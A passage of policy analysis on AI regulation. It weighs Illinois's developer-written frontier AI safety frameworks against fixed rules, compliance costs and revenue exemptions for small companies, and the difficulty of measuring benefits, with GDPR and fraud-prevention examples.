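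Illinois reduces the danger of outdated rules by letting developers write their own safety frameworks and update them every year, but these frameworks can be weak. Lawmakers have to decide whether an outdated rule or a weak framework is worse for each harm. A fixed test is probably better for a well-understood harm such as biased hiring. The flexible approach makes more sense for loss of control over AI agents, where the methods change every few months.

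Compliance also tends to favour large companies, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. The Commission put the average value added by a small or medium-sized company at €174,000 a year, so a new quality management system at €330,000 would use up almost two years of it. Companies that build medical software are usually bigger than that average, which includes hairdressers and cafés, but the expense would still take a far larger share of a ten-person start-up's budget than of Google's.

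Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as Illinois does for those with less than $500 million of revenue. For a company just above that threshold, the $10 million assumed in the break-even calculation would be 2% of revenue. The exemption is sensible for frontier models, which few small companies can afford to train. It works less well for hiring software, because even a small company's program can affect millions of people, as the Commission points out. A threshold can also discourage a company from growing past it.

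The objection that governments rarely measure the benefits is the hardest to answer. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018, and the European Commission still finds its benefits difficult to quantify. The Commission cites an estimate that the law prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion of losses by making companies spend more on cybersecurity. It also cites a survey in which 96% of organisations said privacy spending was worth the money, but the respondents were security and privacy professionals, who are likely to favour spending on their own work.

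A rule may work even if nobody has measured its benefits, but the government can't tell whether it does. Measurement would be easiest for fraud. Banks could introduce a check on suspicious transfers for a randomly chosen half of their customers and compare the two groups' losses a year later. The Illinois audits will be much harder to assess. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine expects the state laws to act as a national standard. If every large developer has to undergo an audit, there will be no similar unaudited companies to compare them with.
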